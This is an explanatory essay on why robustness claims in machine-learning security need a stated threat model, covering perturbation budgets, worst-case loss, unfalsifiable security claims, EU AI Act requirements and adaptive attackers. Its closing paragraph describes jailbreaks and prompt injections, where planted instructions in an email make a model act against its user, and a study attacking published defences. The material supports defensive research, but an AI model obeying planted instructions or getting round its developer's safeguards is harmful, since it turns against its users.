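# Robustness and threat models: why a robustness claim needs a stated threat

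## What a robustness claim says and what a threat model contains

Robustness is a system's ability to keep some property when something disturbs it. Engineers apply the word to bridges, power grids and communication networks, where the disturbances are mostly wind, load and broken parts. In computer security, and in much of machine learning (software that gets its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules), the disturbance is often a person who studies the system and picks whatever will hurt it most. A threat model is a statement of what the defender assumes about that person and which dangers the defender has set aside. Security researchers commonly treat robustness and threat models as inseparable. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) hold in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, that measuring a system's security means measuring it against an adversary's particular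 goals and capabilities.

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For instance, an image classifier in a car might label a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "speed limit". Suppose its developer claims that the classifier is robust. One mistake on an ordinary photograph would hardly disprove the claim, since every classifier makes some. A mistake on a photograph that somebody has painted entirely black wouldn't disprove it either. Other cases fall between these two, such as fog, a sticker on the sign, a tilted camera, or a change to a few hundred pixel values that someone has calculated using a copy of the program. The developer and a critic could disagree indefinitely about whether a mistake in any of these cases would disprove the claim, without either misunderstanding the word "robust".

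In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) give an example of a claim that an auditor can check. A classifier must keep a stated minimum accuracy on test images with Gaussian noise (random variation in the pixel values that follows a bell curve) at a stated severity. The auditor adds the noise, counts the errors and compares the accuracy with the minimum. Bad results in fog would not refute the claim, because it covers only noise. A robustness claim, then, states that a named property of a system holds, within a stated tolerance, against every threat in a stated set. Noise and fog count as threats in this sense even though nobody intends them.

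Disturbances chosen by an attacker are harder to withstand than accidental ones. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. A taxonomy of such attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early cases to spam filters in 2004. Interest grew after 2013, when researchers showed that alterations too small for a person to notice could make deep neural networks mislabel images. Later attacks used physical objects instead of image files, such as printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition or black and white stickers on a road sign. A defence is any change to the system or its training that its designers expect to stop such attacks.

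### Goals, knowledge, capabilities and scope

A threat model is usually described in three parts: the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. This list comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide written after researchers had quickly broken most of the defences published until then. The guide treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, arguing that without one a robustness claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

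The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. An attacker may want any wrong label, or may want a specific one, as in a targeted attack that makes a classifier mistake a stop sign for one particular other sign. Sometimes only one direction of error matters. The makers of a malware detector care whether an attacker can pass off a malicious program as harmless, but have little reason to care whether an attacker can make a harmless program look malicious. Some attackers have goals other than causing wrong answers. NIST distinguishes attacks on integrity, which cause wrong answers, from attacks on availability, which slow the system down or block it, and attacks on privacy, which extract information about the model or its training data.

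Capabilities are what the attacker can do, and some restriction on them is unavoidable. An attacker with a free hand could rewrite the classifier's internal numbers, or swap the photograph of a stop sign for a photograph of something else. Defenders of image classifiers therefore usually assume that the attacker starts from a natural input $x$ and submits an altered version $x'$ that lies close to it:

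$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon .$$

Here $D$ is a distance measure and $\epsilon$ is the budget, the limit on what the attacker may change or use. A budget can also be a number of queries or an amount of computation. The perturbation set is the set of all altered versions that the threat model lets the attacker submit.

The choice of $D$ matters as much as the size of $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the budget caps the change to any single pixel. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, an attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.1 makes a change of $\ell_2$ length $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. If the developer claimed robustness up to an $\ell_2$ length of 1.5, a wrong label on the altered image does not refute the claim, however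 faint the alteration looks. Carlini and colleagues consider such a finding useful, since it may show that the defence has little practical value, but they do not count it as a break of the defence.

A norm ball is the set of inputs within a fixed distance of $x$. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". For example, if a detailed photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, a person will see the same photograph, but the numerical distance may be large. For malware, closeness to the original doesn't matter. The attacker may rewrite the program as heavily as he likes provided that it still does its damage, so the perturbation set contains every version that works.

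A threat model states the attacker's knowledge of the system before the attack. An attacker with white-box access knows the model completely, including its parameters, the numbers set by training. An attacker with black-box access knows nothing about the model's internals and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows the design but not the parameters, are called gray-box. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following a principle the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. An attacker who uses this knowledge to design the attack is called an adaptive attacker.

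A defense can still legitimately rely on a small secret, such as an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn fresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Scope, the remaining ingredient, covers which parts of the system, which harms and which conditions the claim is about. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Security Considerations Guidelines*, their advice for designers of Internet protocols, write that a threat model should identify the threats of concern and explicitly rule out others. Their standard model of the Internet does both. It assumes that the attacker almost completely controls the communication channel and can read, delete, alter and forge messages,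 but that nobody has broken into the computers at either end. A protocol can be robust under that model and still give no protection to a user whose laptop has a virus.

Learned systems need the same kind of boundary. Papernot and colleagues describe the attack surface, the places where an attacker can intervene, as a chain that runs from the sensor through digital processing and the model to the action taken on its output. A claim about altered pixel values covers one part of that chain. It doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with the code that turns the label "stop" into braking, or one who corrupted the training data months earlier. The two best-known families of attack differ in where they intervene. Evasion attacks alter inputs to a finished model, and poisoning attacks alter the data from which the model learns. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a defence against one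 need not protect against the other. An attack outside the set a threat model describes is an unmodelled attack.

### Robustness as a relation

The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Beyond generalization* by analysing the concept of robustness. They observe that in everyday speech, robustness is a property of a single thing. For example, a coffee machine is robust if it generally works. They argue that this usage is hard to apply because it doesn't specify the range of situations, and they replace it with a relation that has four elements.

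The target is whatever has to stay stable, such as a classifier's accuracy. The modifier is the thing that changes, such as the images that reach it. The domain is the range of changes to the modifier that matter. The tolerance is the amount by which the target may move, and it depends on the use: a program that supports clinical decisions should have a smaller one than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. A target is robust to a modifier if no intervention in the domain changes the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with $T$ for the target, $M$ for the modifier, $D_M$ for the domain and $\alpha_T$ for the tolerance,

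$$d_T\big(T,\; T \mid do(M = m)\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for every } m \in D_M .$$

The function $d_T$ measures how far apart two values of the target are. The notation $do(M = m)$, from the theory of causation, means that somebody sets the modifier to $m$ instead of waiting for it to take that value. The inequality concerns what would happen under this intervention, whether or not anyone carries it out, so a robustness claim can be false of a system that no one has attacked.

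Systems theorists had already defined robustness in nearly the same form. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, call a property of a system robust if it stays invariant under a set of perturbations. They put the words for property, system, invariance and perturbations in square brackets, as blanks for the user to fill. Their definition of fragility has the same blanks, and a system can be robust in one way and fragile in another. For example, a network that can run on minimal resources may still collapse when a component fails. The table shows both vocabularies next to a filled-in claim about the road-sign classifier.

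| | Freiesleben and Grote | Alderson and Doyle | Road-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must stay stable | target | property | accuracy on the test images |
| What changes | modifier | implied by the perturbations | pixel values |
| Which changes count | domain | set of perturbations | all changes of $\ell_2$ length up to 1.5 |
| How much loss is acceptable | tolerance | invariance, by a stated measure | at most 5 percentage points |

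A threat model supplies the domain, which is the set of interventions, by stating what the attacker can alter and by how much. The attacker's goals also affect the target, because they determine which errors count. The attacker's knowledge has no obvious place in the formula because the inequality must hold for every $m$ in the domain, including those that an attacker could find only by luck. A claim of this form therefore already covers the best-informed attacker. Knowledge matters when the developer makes a weaker claim, for example that nobody without white-box access will find a harmful alteration.

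A technical report on neural networks that the EU has adopted as a standard comes close to including everything in the domain. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), it defines robustness as maintained performance "under any circumstances". The paper finds definitions at this level too abstract to use and asks for two specifications instead, robustness *of what* and robustness *to what*. The right performance measure also depends on the use. A video filter for children should keep its precision, the share of admitted videos that are harmless, even if it rejects some good ones. A shop that wants to catch thieves may prefer to keep recall, the share of actual thieves that its system flags, and accept false alarms. Freiesleben and Grote add a more basic objection to universal domains, which is that any given model will do badly on some distribution of inputs.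 If a target did stay fixed under every possible intervention on the modifier, the modifier would not be a cause of the target, and the target's robustness would be trivial.

### The worst-case loss

For classifiers, the standard way of putting a number on robustness follows directly from the perturbation set. Carlini and colleagues give it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\Big].$$

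The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The classifier $f$ receives an altered input $x'$, and the loss $L$ measures how wrong its output is, given the true label $y$. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The maximum is the highest loss that any alteration within the budget can cause, found separately for each input. $\mathbb{E}$ averages these maximums over inputs drawn from the data. With the simple loss, one minus this average is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the most damaging alteration allowed.

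Suppose, for example, that four points lie on a line, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units from a decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to the other. All four are on the same side, and the classifier labels them correctly. An attacker with a budget of 1.5 can push only the nearest point across, so the worst-case loss is 1/4 and robust accuracy is 75%. With a budget of 3.5, the attacker can push three points across, and robust accuracy for the same classifier is 25%. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, accuracy falls by 25 percentage points in one domain and by 75 in the other, so a developer with a tolerance of 30 percentage points could call the classifier robust at a budget of 1.5 but not at 3.5.

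If the shifts are instead drawn uniformly at random between 1.5 units to the left and 1.5 to the right, only the nearest point can cross, and it does so in one draw out of six. Expected accuracy is then 23/24, or about 96%, compared with 75% against an attacker with the same budget. This difference is also why people who aren't worried about attackers study the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million of them has slightly less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Someone who deliberately searches for the failure may have a much better chance of finding it.

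A second common measure uses no budget. It is the average distance an attacker must move an input to change its label, which is 2.5 units for the four points. A classifier whose four points all lay exactly 2.5 units from the boundary would have the same average, but its robust accuracy would be 100% at a budget of 1.5 and 0% at 3.5. Which of the two classifiers is more robust therefore depends on the budget, which the average leaves out. The average also depends on how distance is measured. The survey *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) uses a more general form of the worst-case loss, in which any admissible set $\mathcal{S}(x)$ can replace the ball, and concludes that robustness is not an intrinsic property of a model.

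For points on a line, one can find the maximum loss by looking. For an image with thousands of pixels, it is usually infeasible to find the exact maximum, so testers run attacks to approximate it. A successful attack proves that the maximum is at least as high as the loss it causes. A failed attack proves much less, since a better attack may exist. For example, a tester who only pushed the four points away from the boundary would report 100% accuracy at any budget. A guarantee, by contrast, is a proof that the property holds for every attack in the threat model.

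### Neighbouring terms

Four other words often stand in for robustness.

- **Generalisation** is good performance on new data from the same source as the training data. Freiesleben and Grote treat it as necessary for robustness but not sufficient, whereas NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) gives "robustness or generalizability" a single definition.
- **Correctness** is agreement between an output and the right answer for that input, whether or not anything has disturbed the input.
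- **Reliability**, in NIST's usage, is performance as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions; Alderson and Doyle class it as one kind of robustness, to the failure of components.
- **Resilience** is the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, so a service that goes down under attack and recovers in a minute may have it without being robust to that attack.

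A model that generalises well can still be far from robust. Papernot and colleagues cite a model with close to the best accuracy of its day on handwritten digits, which mislabelled 89.4% of the adversarial examples produced by a simple one-step attack. A program can also be robust without being correct. A road-sign program that answers "stop" to every photograph is perfectly stable, because no alteration of the image changes its output. Its accuracy therefore never drops, and it satisfies the four-element definition with a tolerance of zero. The worst-case loss reveals its errors because it compares each output with the true label, not with the program's previous answer.

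## Why "robust" without a stated threat cannot be tested

The program that always answers "stop" withstands altered photographs, but not an attacker who can replace the program. More useful systems also keep their properties against some attackers and lose them to others. The argument for requiring a stated threat begins with the weakest and strongest attackers.

### The two extremes

In *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, a paper on proving that programs keep secrets, Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) note that any system can defend itself against an adversary who observes nothing and corrupts nothing, and that no system can defend itself against an omnipotent one.

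An attacker who can neither read nor change anything has no attacks to try, so the claim that a system withstands all of that attacker's attacks is automatically true. Even a bank account with the password "1234" is secure against someone who cannot reach the login page. An attacker with unlimited power can make any property fail if it can fail at all, if necessary by rewriting the program. The only exceptions are properties that cannot fail, such as a classifier's output being either "stop" or something else.

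Let $R(s, T)$ be the statement that system $s$ keeps the property in question against every threat in the set $T$. Someone who calls $s$ robust without stating $T$ might mean that $R(s, T)$ holds for at least one $T$. Every system meets that standard, since $T$ may be the empty set. Or they might mean that $R(s, T)$ holds for every $T$, which is true of no system, since $T$ may contain every possible threat. Under either reading, "robust" doesn't distinguish one system from another until someone specifies $T$.

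Without $T$, the claim also cannot be usefully tested. Carlini and colleagues start from the rule that an experiment must be able to contradict a scientific claim. Suppose a critic shows a developer an image that the "robust" classifier mislabels. If the developer meant only that the classifier withstands some threats, they can reply that this wasn't one of them, and they can say the same about the next image. If they meant all threats, the photograph painted black already refutes the claim, and nobody has learned anything about the classifier. The rule also applies to researchers who have no attacker in mind and study robustness to measure progress in machine learning.

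Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes a related asymmetry in computer security. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because even one that has run for years without trouble may have an undiscovered flaw. One attack can therefore refute the claim that a measure is sufficient for security, but nothing can refute the claim that it is necessary, because that would require showing that a system without the measure is secure. Herley reports using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but anyone who considers such passwords insecure can answer that the attack hasn't come yet.

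Critics need a stated threat as much as developers do. If a critic names neither an attack nor a date, "this classifier is not robust" is as hard to refute as "this password is insecure". A robustness claim with a stated threat model is easier to test because it asserts that a design withstands a given set of attacks, so any successful attack from that set refutes it.

Observation can correct only some of a threat model's assumptions. Herley separates assumptions about what attackers cannot do, such as solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time, from assumptions about what they can do, such as obtain the file of scrambled passwords. A successful attack shows that an assumption of the first kind is wrong, but no observation can do this for the second kind, so defenders keep adding precautions and have no evidence that would let them drop any. Herley cites a calculation of the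 resulting burden on users. Someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords who follows the advice to use a different password for every account must remember 4,525 random bits, about as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

### Larger and smaller threat models

One threat model contains another if its set of threats includes all of the other's. Robustness passes down from the larger set to the smaller:

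$$T \subseteq T' \;\text{ and }\; R(s, T') \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R(s, T).$$

If $T$ is a subset of $T'$, a system that survives every attack in $T'$ also survives every attack in $T$. The reverse does not follow, since $T'$ may contain an attack that is missing from $T$. A system that falls to an attack in $T$ also fails under every threat model that contains $T$. This is why, as Carlini and colleagues note, robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers but not the other way round. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can ignore them and carry out any attack that an outsider could.

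The definitions in Kanniwadi and Myers make the ordering easy to see. They describe an attacker's power by two sets of program variables, those the attacker can read and those the attacker can overwrite. One attacker is at least as powerful as another if both of their sets include the other's. At the bottom of this order both sets are empty, and at the top both contain every variable. Many pairs of attackers in between are not ordered at all, which matters for anyone who tests threats one at a time. Take a one-line program from the same paper:

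$$p := u \times s .$$

Here $s$ is a secret, and $u$ is initially zero. An attacker who can only read $p$ sees a zero and learns nothing about $s$. An attacker who can only overwrite $u$ can set it to 1 but cannot see the result. An attacker who can do both can set $u$ to 1 and then read $s$ from $p$. A defender who tested reading and overwriting separately would find no leak. More generally, a system that survives two lists of attacks, each requiring a different capability, may still fail against an attacker with both capabilities, who can carry out attacks that are on neither list.

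### "More robust than"

A developer cannot avoid choosing a threat model by claiming only that one system is more robust than another, because that comparison also cannot be tested without a stated threat. Suppose two classifiers label points in the plane as positive or negative. Classifier A uses the sign of $x_1$, and classifier B uses the sign of $x_1 + x_2$. Both correctly label the point $(6, 3)$ as positive.

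If an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 5, $x_1$ can fall no lower than 1, so A keeps its label. The same attacker can move the point to $(1, -2)$, where the sum is $-1$, so B fails. Now suppose the attacker may instead move the point up to 6.2 units in a straight line in any direction. A's boundary is 6 units away, so the attacker can cross it. B's boundary, the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, is $9/\sqrt{2} \approx 6.36$ units away, so the attacker cannot reach it.

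| Changes the attacker may make | Lowest $x_1$ (A) | Lowest $x_1 + x_2$ (B) | Keeps its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate by up to 5 | 1 | −1 | only A |
| Straight-line distance up to 6.2 | −0.2 | 0.23 | only B |
| Any change within either limit | −0.2 | −1 | neither |
| Only changes within both limits | at least 1 | at least 0.23 | both |

Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so inclusion can't be used to decide which classifier is more robust. The coordinate-wise limit allows a square whose corners lie about 7.07 units from the point, outside the circle of radius 6.2, while the circle extends past the square's sides. The appropriate distance measure depends on the data and the use.

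Some comparisons do hold without a threat model. A third classifier that calls a point positive whenever $x_1 > -10$ keeps its label at $(6, 3)$ under every shift that A withstands, and under others, so no choice of permitted shifts could make it less robust than A at that point. However, if the true boundary is at $x_1 = 0$, it mislabels every point between $-10$ and $0$. When each of two systems withstands something the other does not, as with A and B, each is more robust than the other under some threat model.

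Herley finds the same difficulty in advice such as "security is improved if passwords are changed regularly". If people who follow the advice suffer just as many break-ins as people who don't, its defenders can still say that it helps under certain conditions, as lifeboats help passengers only when a ship sinks. They can also say that attackers may have found an easier way in, or that the attack may be so rare that only a study of millions of users would detect a difference. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, so that equal outcomes under those conditions refute the claim.

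### Official definitions

Several official definitions of robustness name no threat. The phrase "under any circumstances", from the technical report that the EU adopted, also appears in two international standards. ISO/IEC 25059, on the quality of AI systems, applies it to functional correctness, according to the software-quality site arc42. ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard for AI, applies it to a system's level of performance. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989 was still the published one in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Taken literally, "any circumstances" includes an omnipotent attacker, so no system is robust. NIST's 2023 text on AI risks instead uses "a variety of circumstances", which, taken just as literally, almost any system meets, since two easy conditions already make a variety.

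A definition can require that a threat be specified without naming one. These texts only have to explain a concept, so they need not name a particular threat, just as a definition of length need not mention a particular number of metres. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, on assessing neural networks, defines stability as the ability to produce invariant output "under specified perturbations on input", so an assessor using this definition has to ask which perturbations before starting. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* reproduces, for systems engineers, a 2010 definition that at least names two kinds of trouble, invalid inputs and stressful environmental conditions.

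Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes robustness a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties and names kinds of attack, including data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. This is more specific than "any circumstances", but it sets no budget and makes no assumption about the attacker's knowledge. An image with one altered pixel and an image with half its pixels replaced could both be adversarial examples. Herley warns about vague conditions such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker", because nobody can show convincingly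 that they have been met. "Appropriate" has the same weakness until somebody defines it.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act never defines robustness. They infer from its structure that robustness concerns unintentional causes and cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones. What machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness therefore falls mostly under cybersecurity in the Act. However, one of the Act's recitals (introductory passages that explain the binding articles) still includes resistance to deliberate manipulation in "technical robustness". Nolte and colleagues trace this to ethics guidelines from 2019, which did not yet separate robustness from cybersecurity.

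The EU leaves the details to technical standards, and if a provider follows an approved standard, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission originally asked for these standards by April 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to make them available by the last quarter of 2026. The first standard was approved in June 2026 and concerns quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

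CEN-CENELEC's draft on deliberate attacks, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), contains many elements of a threat model, including clauses on identifying relevant threats, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge during adversarial testing, and acceptance criteria. Its introduction disclaims any guarantee "against all possible attacks". Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 July 2026, according to its entry at DIN, the German standards institute (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Work on a separate standard for robustness began only on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

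### Whether context supplies the threat

One objection is that speakers seldom spell out everything they mean. "Anna is ready" doesn't state what she is ready for, but people who know she has a train to catch understand it. Likewise, a structural engineer who calls a footbridge robust means that it withstands the loads and winds that footbridges ordinarily meet. Researchers who work on the same image benchmark usually know which alterations their colleagues have in mind. On this view, "robust" without a stated threat still means something, because the context supplies the threat.

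This is right when speaker and audience share the context, because the speaker has then in effect stated a threat model and a critic can test the claim. But people who use the word often bring different backgrounds to it. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) discusses detectors for sexually explicit images. Much academic work on adversarial examples assumes alterations too small to notice, but a study cited in the paper found that real spammers use conspicuous ones, such as a large coloured rectangle over part of the picture. An academic and a content moderator could each take "robust to adversarial images" to refer to a different set of images, and each could correctly apply the phrase to a different detector. A lawyer who reads Article 15 and an engineer who reads machine-learning papers would differ even more, since the lawyer may exclude attackers and the engineer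 may consider only attackers.

Attackers have no reason to follow conventions, and conventions leave gaps even among specialists. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count an altered input as an adversarial example only if the classifier labelled the original correctly, while others do not require this. Two teams could therefore use the same budget and attack and still report different numbers.

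### Robustness as a general trait

One could also object that each test needs a threat but robustness itself does not. People call someone physically fit without naming a sport, and the word is useful because people who run well also tend to climb stairs and carry loads well. Systems might likewise have a general robustness that shows across many threats. This view fits with *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, in which Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) treat robustness as a construct, an abstraction that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from measurable proxies, such as accuracy on a particular dataset. The lack of a single proxy that defines robustness would then be no more of a problem than the lack of a single race that defines fitness. Carlini and colleagues lend the idea some support. They think a system that fails against small, norm-bounded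 changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too, though success doesn't carry over in the same way.

The two-extremes argument does not rule out such a trait. Classifiers A and B show that a ranking can flip when the threat changes, but how often this happens with real systems has to be measured. Even so, anyone who measures general robustness needs a list of threats or a rule for sampling them, and averaging over those threats means deciding how much each one counts. In the plane, a test suite made mostly of coordinate-wise attacks would favour A, and one made mostly of straight-line attacks would favour B.

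The proxies can also lose their value once developers optimise for them. Roth and colleagues call this specification overfitting, where a system improves on the chosen metric at the expense of its main task or of other requirements. Of the 74 papers in their survey, 62 tried to improve the metric they had introduced or adopted, and 48 examined the effect on other metrics. The idea that robustness is a general trait is therefore best stated as a prediction, for example that systems that do better against one named group of threats will also do better against another. Evidence could refute that prediction, but only because it names both groups.

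### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

The most technical challenge is a theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues. Its guarantee holds for any test inputs, with no perturbation set and no limit on the attacker's computing power, even if the attacker has white-box access and knows the correct labels. It might therefore seem that a classifier can be robust without a stated threat.

The learner first trains an ordinary classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples. The attacker studies $h$ and submits $n$ test inputs. The learner examines the whole unlabelled batch before answering and may abstain on some inputs. To decide which, it searches for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than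 a few of them.

This works because the correct labelling rule is itself one of the classifiers in the search. It agrees with $h$ on the training examples, so if $h$ were still making many mistakes on the inputs it had kept, the correct rule would disagree with it there and the search could not have stopped. Honest inputs are mostly safe from rejection, because the procedure never rejects a training example, and fresh examples from the same source resemble those. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, two quantities are at most

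$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta} .$$

The two rates are the share of test inputs that get wrong answers and the share that are rejected although the attacker left them unchanged. $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of possible rules, the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For rules that label everything inside some interval on a line positive, $d$ is 2, since no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. With $d = 2$ and $\delta = 1\%$, $\epsilon^*$ is about 7.6% for 10,000 examples and about 0.9% for a million.

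The guarantee depends on three conditions:

- The system may abstain. Without this option, an attacker who finds a single input that $h$ mislabels can submit 10,000 copies of it and push the error rate to 100%.
- The learner sees a large batch of unlabelled test inputs before it commits itself. If it decided in advance which inputs to accept, the attacker could find one mistake among them and repeat that.
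- The correct labelling rule stays the same between training and testing and belongs to a known class of bounded VC dimension. If the law changes what counts as an illegal image, the guarantee lapses. A version of the result allows for classes that contain only an approximately correct rule, with weaker bounds.

The theorem corrects a hasty version of the two-extremes argument, since an attacker who may submit any input still has limits. The attacker in the theorem cannot change the correct labels, remove the honest training examples or prevent the system from abstaining. The result therefore has a threat model with an enormous set of inputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues state it exactly.

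They can allow such a large set because the property they protect is modest. The bound on rejections covers only inputs the attacker did not alter. If the attacker alters 40% of a batch of 10,000 in the example above, the system may reject up to about 47.6% of the batch. An attacker who wants the system to stop answering can therefore succeed, and so can one who needs only a single mistake, because an error rate of 7.6% allows about 760 mistakes.

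### How much of "empty" survives

Carlini and colleagues write that defences without a threat model are "often" unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable. The word "often" is needed because context can narrow the possible threat sets to a few candidates without choosing between them. If a system withstands every attack in all of those sets, or fails under each set, the verdict is the same whichever one the speaker meant. For example, if the candidates for the point $(6, 3)$ were changes of up to 1 unit per coordinate and changes of up to 1 unit in a straight line, A and B would both count as robust under either limit, so nobody would need to ask which one applied.

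With the original limits of 5 and 6.2, each classifier passes one test and fails the other. Even a complete description of A and B would not tell anyone whether they are robust. "Empty" is therefore too strong for ordinary uses of the word, though it fits a definition that covers "any circumstances" and is read literally. We can conclude only that an unqualified claim has no definite truth value whenever the result depends on which candidate threat set is used. Developers and critics are most likely to disagree about those cases, and further testing cannot settle them until they agree on a set.

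## How goals, knowledge, budget and scope change the verdict

To define a threat model, a developer has to decide the attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and budget, and which harms the claim covers. Changing any one of these can change whether the same system counts as robust.

### Goals

Most tests of classifiers assume either a targeted attacker, who wants one particular wrong label, or an untargeted one, who accepts any wrong label. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Group-based Robustness*, point out that many real attackers would accept any of several wrong labels, but not all of them. Suppose someone alters speed-limit signs to make self-driving cars brake suddenly, so that the cars behind run into them. This attacker gains nothing if a car reads a 60 km/h sign as 80, but succeeds if the car reads it as a stop sign, a no-entry sign or a limit of 20.

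In the slides for their conference talk, Lin and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that protects unreleased exam answers. It knows 50 students and 10 instructors, and only instructors may see the answers. There are 60 × 59 = 3,540 ways to mistake one person for another, but only 50 × 10 = 500 of them mistake a student for an instructor. If attackers could cause any of the other 3,040 errors but none of these 500, the system would do badly against an untargeted attacker but be perfectly robust against students trying to see the answers.

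A targeted test can mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating robustness. Suppose each student could pass for exactly one of ten instructors. If a tester picked an instructor at random for each student to impersonate, about one student in ten would succeed. The tester would report 90% robustness, although every student could get the answers by impersonating the right instructor.

Lin and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a list $\mathcal{I}$ of outcomes that would satisfy the attacker. Each outcome is a set of pairs $(s, t)$, where a pair means that an input whose true class is $s$ receives the label $t$. With $S$ for the students and $T$ for the instructors, the list is

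$$\mathcal{I} = \big\{ \{(s,t)\} : s \in S,\; t \in T \big\}.$$

The goal is untargeted if $s$ and $t$ may be any two different classes, and targeted if $t$ is fixed. Robustness is the probability that the attacker achieves none of the listed goals when starting from sampled inputs and making only permitted changes.

An outcome can also require several errors. In another of their examples, a bank vault opens only when a camera recognises three different members of staff. Suppose three of five burglars can fool the camera. The vault opens if the camera mistakes them for three different employees, but stays shut if it mistakes them all for the same manager. The camera misidentifies 60% of the burglars in both cases, so the error rate per photograph doesn't show whether the vault will open.

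To see whether this matters in practice, Lin and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of several traffic-sign networks, varying only the random starting values. Copies with similar accuracy and similar robustness to the two usual goals often differed widely in how well they resisted the sudden-braking attacker, and the correlations between the new measure and the old ones mostly lay between −0.4 and 0.4. Because the copies were nearly identical, these weak correlations may not carry over to comparisons between very different designs. The researchers also found large differences within single networks trained to recognise faces or everyday objects. When they changed only which classes counted as attackers and which as victims, the robustness figure varied over a wide range, and the figure for the usual goals sometimes fell outside that range.

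### Knowledge

Kerckhoffs wrote his principle for the ciphers of military telegraphs. He required a cipher to remain secure even if the enemy steals the system, so that only the key, a short secret shared by its users, has to stay hidden. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". The principle tells designers what to assume when they judge a design, but doesn't oblige them to publish it. A design is hard to keep secret because builders, operators and former employees all know it, and anyone who gets hold of a device can take it apart. Users can also replace a leaked key by choosing another, which is easier than replacing every device after a design leaks.

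In machine learning, the principle applies to the distinction between static and adaptive attackers. A static test uses a fixed collection of attacks, usually ones that worked on earlier systems. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* why such tests are easy to pass. An attack that ignores the defender's model produces inputs from a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. An adaptive attack depends on the model, so each change to the model also changes the attack, and the defender has no fixed distribution to learn.

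Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how much this matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots, by attacking 12 published defences. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce material that its developer forbids. Others are meant to stop prompt injections, in which a third party plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The defences reword the model's instructions, train it on known attacks, screen text with a separate filter, or run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

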